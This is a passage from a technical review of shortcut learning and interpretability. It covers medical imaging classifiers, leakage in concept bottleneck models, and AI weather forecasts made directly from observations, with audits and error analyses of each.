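Size does not explain the ranking. Hibou-L, the larger of two sister models, had the worst median (−0.44), while the smaller Hibou-B had −0.09. H0-mini, a small model distilled from H-optimus-0, scored 0.17, compared with 0.05 for H-optimus-0 itself. A general model trained on ordinary photographs also scored 0.05, better than 11 of the 20 pathology models, though it was worse at recognising tumours. Grisi and colleagues point out that the models differ in training data and method as well as scale, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. *Robustifying pathology foundation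 models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes an attempt to repair ten existing models.

*RoentMod* (2025) describes an image generator that adds a single abnormality to a normal chest X-ray. When researchers tested diagnostic models on the edited images, every model, including two foundation models, also changed its predictions for conditions that had not been added. Some of these changes may be reasonable, since fluid in the lungs can look like pneumonia, but adding fluid also changed the predicted probability of a hernia. Adding a lung mass raised the predicted probability of every other condition even in Ark+, the foundation model that *RoentMod* rates as least dependent on shortcuts.

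Another well-known shortcut occurs in detecting pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, and a network can detect the drain instead of the collapse. In 2020, one network scored an AUC of 0.94 on images with drains and only 0.77 on those without. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, found a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812, in classifiers trained on the internal numbers of MedCLIP, a medical vision-language model. The smaller gap may not mean progress, because many of the drain labels came from another network, and three of the five images the researchers inspected had a drain that the labels missed. They also found other signs of a drain shortcut in MedCLIP's layers, and concluded that scale alone does not make a model robust.

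### Auditing a classifier from its outputs

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out a procedure for finding such failures before they harm patients. Auditors define what the system is for, list the ways it could fail, rank these by severity and likelihood, collect the system's documentation and then test it. They look for patterns among its errors, compare its performance across subgroups, and alter or select inputs to provoke failures.

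Liu and colleagues count a correct output as an error if a flawed process produced it, because the same process is likely to go wrong later. This definition is sensible but hard to apply to a merged system, since a reviewer who examines only the wrong diagnoses will miss correct ones that depended on a metal token. Liu and colleagues also argue that auditors can get most of the benefit of seeing a model's code and parameters by submitting new cases to it. This is more plausible for finding failures than for explaining them. For a system with several components, they recommend collecting records on each one, but a merged system may not have separate components to examine.

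In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) applied the procedure to their own hip-fracture detector, which they had trained on 45,786 X-rays of single hips from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. On 400 test images, half of them with fractures, the detector had an AUC of 0.994, while five radiologists averaged 0.969. It missed nine fractures and raised one false alarm.

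They then tested the detector, without retraining it, on 81 X-rays from Stanford in California. The AUC was still 0.980, but the detector missed 10 of 40 fractures, which would have made it unusable there. The network gave most fractures a higher score than most healthy hips, but many of the fracture scores fell below the cutoff chosen for Adelaide. Lowering the cutoff from 0.62 to 0.0001 raised the share of fractures detected from 75% to 97%, but caused more false alarms. The failure therefore came at least partly from the final step, applying the cutoff. This does not explain why the Stanford images produced such low scores. The team also chose the new cutoff using the same 81 images, so it might not work as well on others.

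Subgroup tests by age, sex and type of fracture found nothing alarming. But such tests can find a shortcut only if the relevant feature was recorded, and the team could not compare scanners because their data did not record which machine had taken each image. This gap was serious because Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, had already shown that information about patients and their care could drive hip-fracture predictions.

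Reviewing the errors one by one was more productive. A radiologist noticed that several involved abnormal bones, for example from Paget's disease, which disturbs the structure of bone. The team searched the 400 images and found six such cases. The detector had been wrong on three of the six, compared with 2.5% of all images. Six cases are too few to establish an error rate, but they give a hospital reason to be careful with abnormal bones. The team could not tell from the review whether the detector misread the abnormal bone or had learned a poor rule for judging it.

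### The fracture that the network missed

One of the nine missed fractures was surprising because the broken pieces had moved far apart, which a doctor would have seen easily. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues investigated with *saliency maps*, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Their method, Grad-CAM, uses a late layer of the network, made up of coarse grids that each respond to some visual pattern. It calculates how strongly the "fracture" score depends on each grid, adds the grids together using those strengths as weights, and lays the result over the X-ray.

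The maps tended to highlight the inner edge of the upper thigh bone, which is part of Shenton's line, a smooth curve that doctors also check for breaks. They rarely highlighted the outer edge, even when it was clearly broken and the network had correctly reported a fracture. In the fracture that the network missed, the outer edge was broken, but the displaced pieces happened to form a plausible unbroken curve on the inner side. The network may have treated this curve as a sign of a healthy hip, but the team acknowledged that a single error was not enough to tell.

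So they could not tell whether the network had missed the broken outer edge, or had detected it but given more weight to the inner curve. If one network had outlined the bones and a second had classified the outline, a radiologist could have checked whether the outline showed the break.

Another weakness of saliency maps is that they show where an influential feature is, but not what it is. In the pneumonia study, most regions of an NIH chest X-ray were enough to identify the hospital, so a map that highlights the lungs could come from a network that detects pneumonia or from one that recognises the hospital from the image quality in that area.

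Altered images give stronger evidence. Liu and colleagues recount that DeGrave and colleagues misled a COVID-19 model by changing the left-right markers and the position of the shoulders. If moving only a marker changes the diagnosis, the network relies on the marker. But an auditor has to suspect the marker first, and a hospital's overall image quality is much harder to edit out without also disturbing the signs of disease. Researchers are also looking for the internal mechanisms, but *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that these are not well documented in medical AI, although the shortcut behaviour is.

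### Merging or biased data?

A separately trained measurement stage could learn the same shortcuts. Suppose a pneumonia system had first used a network trained to report consolidation, cloudy areas of lung that are a common sign of pneumonia. In the data of Zech and colleagues, 59.7% of Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled with consolidation, compared with only 4.2% of NIH ones. Recognising the hospital would therefore have helped this network predict the label too, and calling its output "consolidation" would have made it seem medically sound. The two-network eye system also failed on a new scanner because of its measurement stage.

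Grisi and colleagues provide direct evidence that separate training is not enough to prevent shortcut learning. They left the foundation models unchanged and trained simple classifiers on the models' internal numbers, using data in which diagnosis and medical centre were increasingly correlated. The classifiers still learned to use the centre as a shortcut, and they lost the most accuracy on models with low margins. However, people cannot read the numbers passed between the two stages, so the experiment does not test whether a readable interface would have helped.

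The type of label probably affects whether a model learns a shortcut. A token in the corner of an image can be enough to predict a one-word label for the whole image, but it helps much less in tracing the outline of a diseased area. The second stage could still learn a shortcut from a traced map, such as using chest drains to diagnose a collapsed lung. But people could see the drains on the map, and developers could remove them from it and retrain the second stage.

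Testing at outside hospitals exposed many of these failures without access to the networks' internal workings. Pedersen and colleagues cite a comparison across four chest X-ray collections in which no network design was consistently robust, and the failures depended more on the dataset than on the design. But outside tests miss shortcuts that exist everywhere. A model that detects drains may do well at every hospital, since they all treat collapsed lungs with drains, but miss the untreated patient who has just arrived in the emergency department. Zech and colleagues warned of this in 2018.

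To separate the effect of merging from that of biased data, researchers would have to vary both. Let G be a model's AUC at familiar hospitals minus its AUC at an outside one. The extra harm from merging is then

[G(merged, biased) − G(merged, balanced)] − [G(two-stage, biased) − G(two-stage, balanced)]

The pneumonia experiment gives an estimate of the first bracket. G was 0.258 (0.899 − 0.641) with pneumonia rates of 9.9% and 0.1%, and 0.007 with equal rates, so the bias added about 0.25. None of the studies above measured the second bracket. If it is also about 0.25, biased data explain the whole loss, but if it is close to zero, the two-stage design prevents the loss.

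The two-stage system would also learn from hand-traced images, which might help regardless of the interface. A fair experiment therefore needs another merged network that learns from the same tracings through a side branch, like the display branch in Mobileye's design. It also needs many more than 39 outside cases of disease. The researchers could test error attribution as well as accuracy by planting a known shortcut in the training images and measuring how long auditors take to find it in each system.

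## Concept bottleneck models: joint training of a readable middle layer

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first scores a list of features that people have named, called concepts, such as a bone spur on a knee X-ray, and then predicts the final answer from those scores alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained such networks on the same data in several ways, keeping the two stages apart in some and training them together in one. Their work is therefore closer to a controlled experiment on merging the stages than the medical studies above are. Later researchers found that the scores often carry information beyond what the concepts' names describe, and that correcting a score can then turn a right answer into a wrong one.

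### Three ways to train the same network

To build such a model, a developer takes an ordinary image network, resizes one of its later layers to hold one number per concept, and adds a penalty for getting the concepts wrong. The layers up to that point are the measurement stage *h*, the layers after it are the prediction stage *g*, and the concept scores are the interface. For an image *o* with true concept values s₁, s₂, … and correct answer *y*, joint training minimises

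L_task(g(h(o)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_concept(hⱼ(o), sⱼ)

summed over all the training images. The first term penalises wrong answers and the second penalises wrong concepts, while λ sets how much the concepts count. If λ is zero, this is ordinary end-to-end training.

The other two methods train *h* on the concepts alone. In sequential training, *g* then learns from the scores that *h* produces, so it can adapt to the recurring mistakes of *h*, as in the Moorfields eye system, but *h* cannot adapt to *g*. In independent training, *g* learns from the true concept values and receives the output of *h* only once the system is in use.

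Koh and colleagues tried all three on two tasks. The first was grading arthritis severity from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists had recorded. The second was identifying 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour. For comparison, they also trained two merged networks, one without the concepts and one that predicted them in a side branch, the way Mobileye's design produces its display.

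| Training | Knee grade, typical error | Knee concepts, typical error | Wrong bird species | Wrong bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Merged, no concepts | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |
| Merged, concepts in a side branch | 0.425 | – | 16.2% | – |

(The typical error is the root mean square error. For the merged network without concepts, the concept errors are those of simple classifiers that tried to recover the concepts from its internal numbers.)

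The readable layer did not make predictions worse on the knee task, but it did on the bird task. The fairest comparison for birds is with the side-branch network, which learned from the same concept labels but did not have to predict from the concepts alone. It got the species wrong 16.2% of the time, compared with 19.9% for joint training and 24.0% for independent training. The bottleneck therefore added about 8 percentage points of error with independent training and about 4 with joint training.

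Koh and colleagues also ran the kind of shortcut experiment that the X-ray studies lacked. They cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own type of background, such as a forest path, then swapped the backgrounds in the test images. The merged network misclassified 62.7% of the test images, while the joint and independent models each misclassified 48.2%. Many species share each concept, so a concept such as "black wing" appeared against many backgrounds in training, which made the background a poor clue to it. The bottleneck did not prevent all the damage, since the joint model still got concepts wrong more than twice as often as on the ordinary photographs. Koh and colleagues also did not report results for the side-branch network, so some of the benefit might come from the concept labels rather than the bottleneck.

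### Correcting a concept to find the fault

Suppose a model grades a healthy knee as severely arthritic. A radiologist reads the concept scores, finds a high score for a bone spur that is not in the X-ray, sets that score to zero and reruns the prediction stage. If the grade is now right, the misread spur caused the error. If she corrects every concept and the grade is still wrong, the fault is in the prediction stage, or the list of concepts omits something the grade depends on. In the earlier notation, full correction gives g(s), which separates the misreading error from the predictor error.

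Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by copying the true values from the dataset. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model was slightly worse than the others before any correction but the best once all ten concepts were corrected, because its prediction stage had been trained on true values.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, report figures that can be used to split the total error on the same knee data between the two stages. The prediction stage of their independent model had a typical error of 0.44 when given predicted concepts and 0.16 when given true ones. Perfect readings would therefore remove about 87% of the squared error, which suggests looking for improvements in the measurement stage.

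The 87% is probably too high. The project that collected the X-rays recorded most of the concepts only for people who had arthritis in at least one knee, and the researchers entered zeros for everyone else, so a row of zeros suggests a low grade whatever the X-ray shows. The bird corrections have a worse problem. Because the individual labels were unreliable, Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the features recorded in most of that species' photographs. Correcting enough of these concepts therefore effectively gives the model the name of the species.

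The test also depends on *g* using each score as a measure of the concept named in its label. When Koh and colleagues reduced λ from 1 to 0.01 in the joint knee model, replacing all the predicted concepts with true ones slightly increased the error. The new river gauge had the same effect on its predictor.

### How a concept score can carry a hidden signal

Suppose, for example, that a clinic has a batch of knee X-rays too blurred to show whether there is a bone spur, but the width of the joint still shows whether the arthritis is severe or mild. Half the knees have severe arthritis and half have mild. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that half of each group have a spur, so knowing whether a knee has one would not help to grade it.

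If the measurement stage outputs only its evidence about the spur, it gives every X-ray a score of 0.5. The prediction stage then has no information to distinguish the X-rays, so it can do no better than assign a probability of 0.5 to each of the two equally likely answers. The usual logarithmic loss for that prediction is ln 2, or 0.693.

Joint training can do better by moving the spur score to 0.51 for severe knees and 0.49 for mild ones. The prediction stage learns a steep rule for turning the score *c* into a probability of severe arthritis:

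P(severe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−500(c − 0.5)))

A score of 0.51 gives a probability of 99.3% and a score of 0.49 gives 0.7%, so every grade is right, and the task loss falls from 0.693 to 0.007. The concept loss rises only from 0.6931 to 0.6933. The total loss therefore falls unless λ, the weight on the concept loss, is above about 3,400.

This is leakage, but the scores do not look suspicious. A score of 0.51 rounds to "spur" and 0.49 rounds to "no spur". Both are plausible readings of a blurred image. Each is right half the time, as a guess would be, so a test of concept accuracy would show nothing unusual.

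Now the clinic takes sharper X-rays, and a radiologist enters the true value, 1 or 0, for each spur. The prediction stage then grades every knee with a spur as severe and every knee without one as mild, with near certainty. Half of these grades are wrong, although all of them were right before the correction. The correction test would attribute the errors to the prediction stage, because it gave wrong answers from true concepts. But retraining that stage on true spur values would not help, since they contain no information about the grade, and the fault is in the private code that the two stages developed together.

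Rounding the scores before passing them on does not remove this signal, because 0.51 becomes 1 and 0.49 becomes 0. Rounding would remove a signal carried by small differences between confident scores, such as 0.97 for mild knees and 0.99 for severe ones, because both round to 1.

### Leakage in trained models

Margeloiu and colleagues tested for leakage by giving the knee model only one concept at a time. A predictor given only the true value of the tenth concept had a typical error of 0.80. The independent model's error was 0.79, but the joint model's was 0.44, almost as low as its error with all ten concepts (0.42). In the joint model, a single number labelled as one clinical feature must have carried most of the network's information about the knee. The other nine concepts gave similar results.

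Training the measurement stage separately does not prevent this. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to classify images of handwritten digits by whether they showed a 4 and whether they showed a 5. They had removed all the 4s and 5s, so the true answer to both was always no. They then froze this network and trained a second one to predict from its two scores whether the digit was odd or even. The second network was right 69% of the time, although the true answers would have allowed only 50%.

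The first network, *h*, was never trained to tell odd from even, so its training did not reward encoding that distinction in its scores. But its score for "is it a 4" depends on how much the image resembles a 4, and a 9 resembles a 4 more than a 0 does. Small differences in the scores therefore carry information about the digit's shape, which the second network, *g*, learned to use. Sequential training stops rewarding *h* for encoding extra information, but *g* can still use any that is there. Independent training prevents *g* from learning to use it, because *g* is not trained on these scores.

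Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues made the answer depend on three unrelated yes-or-no facts and labelled only two of them. A predictor given the true values of those two reached an AUC of 0.875. The joint model reached 0.999, because its two scores also carried information about the third fact. They then added an unlabelled number to the middle layer to hold the third fact, but it did not do so consistently, and the labelled scores still contained information beyond the facts they were meant to represent.

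### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure how much more a concept's score reveals about the answer than its true value does. For concept *i*, with score ĉᵢ and true value cᵢ, their measure is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

where I is mutual information, as in Billa's formula for speech, and H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone sees the image. In the blurred-knee example, the score determines the grade completely and the true spur value reveals nothing about it, so the measure takes its maximum value of 1. A companion measure does the same for what one concept's score reveals about another's.

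Ordinary accuracy figures can fail to reveal the problem. Parisini and colleagues trained two joint models on pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and the other with λ = 0.01. Both had perfect accuracy on the concepts and the answers, to three decimal places. When the researchers replaced every concept score with its true value, the model with λ = 0.1 was as accurate as a predictor trained on true concepts, while the model with λ = 0.01 was 67 percentage points less accurate. Across eight tests, including birds and skin lesions, the leakage measure's correlation with this kind of loss was between 0.49 and 0.84, so it is a useful warning but not a substitute for actually correcting the concept scores.

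Raising λ reduced leakage but did not eliminate it. Above a λ of about 10, the models often failed to learn the task properly or began to leak more. A simple, readable prediction stage can also make the concept scores less trustworthy. Parisini and colleagues also found more leakage when this stage was too simple to express the true relation between concepts and answer, because joint training then moved part of the calculation into the concept scores.

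A failed correction is good evidence of leakage, but a successful one does not rule it out. Concept embedding models, a popular variant, represent each concept by two lists of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction selects between them. Developers often apply random corrections during training so that the model learns to use them. On two of five datasets, Parisini and colleagues found that the list matching the truth had come to contain more information about the final answer than the other list. Choosing "spur present" could then fix the grade because of this extra information, and the radiologist would wrongly conclude that the misread spur had caused the error. They also cite an earlier experiment in which removing up to 90% of the bird concepts barely changed the accuracy of such models.

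*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes another test, which does not require measuring information. The test shuffles the concept labels among the images and then retrains the model. The shuffled labels are unrelated to the images or the answers, so if the model still predicts the answers well, information must be leaking through the concept layer.

Several groups have tried to remove leakage through training. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds a component that predicts each internal representation from its concept alone, which discourages the representation from holding other information. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a penalty on excess information and reports lower leakage on three datasets. That result relies on two older scores that Parisini and colleagues had found unreliable. Both scores were well above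 zero for models designed so that they could not leak, and one tended to fall as leakage rose. The penalty may work, but these scores are weak evidence that it does.

### What separation costs

The surest protection against leakage is to train the stages independently and pass only yes-or-no values between them. Parisini and colleagues found no significant leakage in models of this kind. Mahinpei and colleagues are more doubtful, because even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no values can together describe an image quite well. A predictor may therefore use a long list of concepts as a code for the image, although this is not leakage in the sense used here, since each value is correct. The bird labels make this more likely because they are identical for every member of a species.

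Independent training also does not stop the measurement stage from learning its own shortcuts. Margeloiu and colleagues' saliency maps for the concept "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird in both the independent and joint models.

The loss in accuracy depends on how complete the list of concepts is. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) reports results with only 22 of the 112 bird concepts. The independent model identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A model with the same 22 concepts and a side channel of 500 unlabelled numbers, which also feed the prediction stage, identified 73.3%. Its concept scores were about as accurate as the independent model's.

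Side channels often make corrections useless, because the prediction stage doesn't have to use the concepts. To fix this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a second task loss during training, calculated with every concept set to its true value. The prediction stage then has to give good answers from true concepts, and the side channel learns to supply information the concepts lack. With this second loss, correcting concepts improved the answers again. The five inputs with the largest weights for each species were also nearly the same as in the independent model, with an average of 4.3 out of five in common. This is reassuring, but 500 small weights can still decide the outcome together, and the extra 26 percentage points must come from something outside the concepts.

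Correcting every concept is also unrealistic when there are dozens of them. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) used Espinosa Zarlenga's remedy to train bird models with 50 concepts and a side channel. They then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. Correcting all 50 helped slightly on average, but in 91.2% of the orders, the average loss was at some point higher than with no corrections. The prediction stage had learned which concept errors and side-channel values usually occur together, and partial corrections produced combinations that were not in its training data. Penalising harmful partial corrections during training reduced the 91.2% to 51.4%, with almost no change in accuracy.

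These increases in loss were small, so a user who only wants better answers may not mind them, but they matter more to someone looking for the cause of an error. The model may have misread a concept even when correcting that concept alone makes the answer worse. If an answer stays wrong after every correction, the fault may be in the side channel, which nobody can read.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the concepts are incomplete, a model without leakage cannot fully explain its answers either, so people may as well have the more accurate one. Parisini and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion for high-risk uses. They describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsy features such as tumour grade, although the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If signs of spread leak into the tumour-grade score, a doctor who corrects the grade also erases that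 information. Parisini and colleagues advise against using any concept model when nobody can supply the missing concepts. Their advice is better for finding the source of errors, because the independent model's low accuracy makes it obvious that the concepts are insufficient, whereas a side channel conceals this.

Completing the list of concepts is expensive because a task with *m* concepts multiplies the cost of annotation by *m*, as Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring What Matters*. They reviewed 123 papers on concept models and found at least one problem with the concepts in each of the ten most popular datasets, such as noisy, missing or subjective labels. The bird dataset, which 72 of the papers used, had all of these problems. Concept labels can offset part of their cost by reducing the number of examples needed. The sequential knee model of Koh and colleagues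 matched the merged network with only about a quarter of the X-rays. But each of those X-rays needed ten concept labels and a grade, so the model still required almost three times as many labels as grading every X-ray in the full set.

Foundation models can reduce the need to label concepts by hand. A language model proposes the concepts, and a vision-language model scores how well each image matches them. Parisini and colleagues expect such systems to leak like other sequentially trained ones, because the prediction stage learns from continuous scores. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports strong leakage in a well-known example. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that these systems also tend to be less accurate than merged networks. Someone still has to label at least a test set by hand before running the correction test.

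Skirzyński and colleagues describe a newer design that avoids training the second stage. A language model assigns probabilities to a fixed set of answers for each of the developer's questions and chooses among them. The developer's rule then turns the chosen answers into a decision, such as whether an AI agent may take its next action. If the developer bases the rule on what the answers mean, the rule cannot come to rely on a hidden code in them. But a developer who keeps adjusting the rule's cutoffs until the decisions look right is doing sequential training by hand, and the rule may come to depend on the language model's recurring mistakes.

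## Weather forecasts made directly from observations

Traditional weather forecasts start from a readable estimate of the present atmosphere, made from observations, that gives the temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at every point on a global grid. Since 2024, several groups have built AI systems that forecast directly from raw observations. Some of these systems still produce the estimate as an intermediate step, while others do not. Where researchers can read and replace the estimate, they have measured how much of a forecast's error comes from errors in it.

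### The traditional chain

Weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and satellites supply millions of measurements every six hours. These measurements leave large gaps, and satellites measure radiation, which indicates temperature and moisture only indirectly. *Data assimilation* combines the measurements with a short forecast made a few hours earlier (the *background*) to produce a best estimate of the whole atmosphere (the *analysis*). A forecast model then starts from the analysis and calculates how the weather will develop. Data assimilation is the measurement stage, the analysis is the interface, and the forecast model is the prediction stage.

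The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose forecasts are the usual standard of comparison, uses 4D-Var. This method searches for a starting state that is close to the background and that also fits the next several hours of measurements when the forecast model runs it forward. The search takes many runs of the model. *HealDA* (Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) cites a breakdown in which data assimilation used about 40% of ECMWF's operational computing.

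The two stages are less independent than the two networks in the Moorfields eye system, because 4D-Var uses the forecast model to produce the analysis. A fault in the model can therefore distort the analysis. Nobody has a complete record of the true atmosphere to compare the analysis with, so meteorologists check it against measurements that the assimilation did not use, or against another analysis.

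The first successful AI weather models, such as GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, replaced only the forecast model. They learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of several decades of weather that ECMWF made by data assimilation, and they still need an analysis to start from. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) points out that analyses have known biases, particularly in rainfall and surface temperature, and that the latest one is always six to twelve hours out of date. *AI-Direct Observation Prediction* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) adds that ERA5 uses less than 5% of the available observations. It also cites an estimate that better starting states could extend useful forecasts by four to five days, while better forecast models could add only one or two.

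### Systems that start from observations

Aardvark Weather, published in 2025, has three networks. An encoder turns observations into an analysis on a coarse global grid, a processor moves the analysis forward one day at a time, and a decoder converts the result into forecasts for individual weather stations. *Huracan* (Ni, Weyn and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft system with one network for assimilation and another for forecasting. *FuXiWeather2* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar division. Both teams trained their two networks together but kept an explicit atmospheric state between them. Because of this joint training, the analyses could in principle carry hidden signals like those in concept bottleneck models.

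ECMWF's GraphDOP has no explicit state and takes only observations as input, with no analysis (*GraphDOP*, 2024). It converts 12 hours of observations into an internal state, from which it predicts the observations of the next 12 hours. *Using Data Assimilation Tools to Dissect GraphDOP* (Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues, 2025) examined a version whose internal state has 40,320 points around the globe and 1,024 numbers at each point. Nobody has assigned those numbers a physical meaning, so people cannot directly read GraphDOP's estimate of the present atmosphere. A decoder can turn the numbers into a temperature map, but GraphDOP calculates the first 12 hours of its forecast directly from the numbers. To look further ahead, it feeds its predicted observations, which people can read, back in as if they were new measurements.

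AIFS-DOP is a newer ECMWF system that also learns from observations. According to Meteorological Technology International's *Machine learning opens new possibilities for global atmospheric reanalysis*, it reconstructs a complete atmospheric state, and researchers have used it to make a prototype record of the weather from 1981 to 2022.

Google's WeatherNext 3 still starts from analyses, using two from ECMWF that are six hours apart, but it adds hourly satellite images. At 14:00, for example, the newest available analysis describes the atmosphere at 06:00, while the newest images are from 13:00. The images bypass the analysis, much as the raw scan bypassed the tissue map in the later eye-disease system, so an analysis that looks right does not guarantee that the network read the images correctly. Rasp and colleagues also found that analyses help where observations are scarce. Their forecasts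 for individual locations had strong biases in places with few stations, such as the Andes and the Himalayas, until they added artificial stations with values copied from analyses.

Zhao, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models*, built a regional system, ObsCast, that uses no analyses from physics-based models. Its analysis network learns from weather station data and then supplies the training targets for a forecast network. Only the forecast network runs in use, although training ties part of its starting state to physical quantities. Few other systems are this independent of physical models. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, note that even systems driven by observations rely on data products with physical modelling built into them.

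Many of the comparisons below involve an *ensemble*, a set of slightly different forecasts whose spread indicates how uncertain the forecast is. Aardvark originally produced only one forecast, but Almeida, Otero and colleagues converted it into an ensemble in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026).

| System | Explicit atmospheric state | Skill as of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aardvark, ensemble version | Yes | Error score 71% worse than ECMWF's ensemble at day 1, and 9–17% worse by day 10 |
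| Huracan | Yes | As good as or better than ECMWF's ensemble on 80.2% of scores |
| FuXiWeather2 | Yes | Better than ECMWF's high-resolution forecast on 91% of scores |
| AIFS-DOP | Yes | Promising preliminary results |
| GraphDOP | No | Strong near the ground, but behind ECMWF's physics-based model in the upper air after a day or two |
| ObsCast | Only to make training targets | Better than operational models on most near-surface scores up to 18 hours ahead |
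| WeatherNext 3 | Yes, supplied by ECMWF | State of the art among global ensembles |

GraphDOP has improved quickly. In June 2025, ECMWF (2025) put its upper-air forecasts one to two days behind those of the physics-based model. In *AI-DOP*, Boucher, Alexe and colleagues (2026) tested a later version on June 2022. In the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, its upper-air forecasts were about as accurate as the physics-based model's for the first 24 to 36 hours and then fell behind. For temperature two metres above the ground, its typical error started at 1.8 K, compared with 2.4 K for the physics-based model, and the two converged by day four. For wind at ten metres, GraphDOP was more accurate for all ten days. It may have an advantage near the ground because it learns from the same kinds of station readings that were used to measure the errors. Its errors were larger in winter.

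WeatherNext 3's rainfall forecasts call for similar caution. Google reports error scores up to 50% lower than those of physics-based forecasts when both are measured against IMERG, a set of satellite rainfall estimates. But Rasp and colleagues also trained the model to predict IMERG, so it learned the systematic errors in those estimates as well as the actual rainfall.

### How a starting error grows

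The atmosphere is chaotic, so a small mistake in the analysis becomes a large mistake in the forecast. Gupta and colleagues write the relation as

‖δx_t‖ ≈ ‖δx₀‖ e^((λ + δλ)t)

where ‖δx₀‖ is the size of the error in the starting state and ‖δx_t‖ is its size after time *t*. The rate λ belongs to the weather itself, and δλ is the extra growth that comes from faults in the forecast model. Taking logarithms gives

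ln ‖δx_t‖ ≈ ln ‖δx₀‖ + (λ + δλ)t

which is a straight line when error is plotted on a logarithmic scale against time. The height at which the line starts, its intercept, reflects the measurement stage. Its slope reflects the dynamics, meaning the natural growth of errors plus whatever the forecast model adds.

In the atmosphere, errors roughly double each day, so λ is about ln 2, or 0.69 per day. Suppose a forecast stops being useful when its error reaches 400 units. A forecast that starts with an error of 25 units reaches that threshold on day four, and one that starts with an error of 50 reaches it on day three. Doubling the starting error therefore shortens the useful forecast by one day, whatever threshold we choose. More generally, multiplying the starting error by *r* shortens the useful forecast by log₂(r) doubling times, so a starting error 50% larger would shorten it by about 14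 hours.

The earlier split added misreading and predictor errors together, but here the dynamics multiply the initial mistake, even in a perfect forecast model. A very bad five-day forecast may therefore result from a small misreading, with no fault in the prediction stage.

The relation is a simplification. It implies that a forecast with a perfect starting state would have no error, although a flawed forecast model would soon introduce some. Errors also stop growing exponentially after about a week, when the forecast bears little resemblance to the actual weather.

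The log plot can still give a rough diagnosis of a merged system. In their slides, Boucher and colleagues note that GraphDOP now beats the physics-based model at 12 hours in the upper air, but that its errors grow faster after that. A low start and a steep slope suggest a problem in the learned dynamics, and they are working on how GraphDOP steps forward in time. But the early score covers only the quantities that people measured and scored. If the internal state contained an error in something else, such as the winds over an ocean with few observations, the error could appear only later and look like a problem in the dynamics.

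### Giving existing forecast models a new starting state

Gupta and colleagues tested the measurement stage more directly by building one separately. Their network, HealDA, takes a 24-hour window of about ten million measurements and produces an analysis with 74 quantities at each of 49,152 grid points. It learned to reproduce ERA5 from 2000 to 2021 and never trained with a forecast model. The researchers then ran three existing AI forecast models, FourCastNet3, Aurora and FengWu, from HealDA's analyses for 2022 without changing the models. For comparison, they also ran them from ERA5.

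FourCastNet3 lost at most 12 to 18 hours of useful forecast when it started from HealDA instead of ERA5. Aurora lost about 12 hours and FengWu 18 to 24. The error curves ran nearly parallel, as if the forecasts from HealDA had started several hours earlier. The models had not been trained on HealDA's analyses, and unfamiliar input could have made their errors grow faster. Gupta and colleagues found little sign of this between the first day, when the models were adjusting to the new input, and the end of the first week, so most of the loss came from the starting error.

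They measured that error with the geopotential at 500 hPa, which is roughly the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hPa (about 5.5 km) multiplied by the strength of gravity. HealDA's analyses typically differed from ERA5 by about 50 m²/s², or five metres of height, and ECMWF's operational analyses by about 25 m²/s². Under the rule of daily doubling, starting with twice the error loses one day, which is close to what the experiment found. The agreement is partly luck, because the errors did not double daily. In the FourCastNet3 ensemble, the average forecast's error grew from 46.6 to 67.3 in the first day and to 326 by day five.

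The figure of 25 also probably underestimates the error in a good analysis. ERA5 and the operational analysis use much of the same data and similar methods, so they can contain the same errors. Gupta and colleagues therefore also compared six-hour forecasts with measurements that neither analysis had used. The forecasts from HealDA were slightly worse for every variable, especially upper-level wind, which supports the conclusion without assuming that ERA5 is correct.

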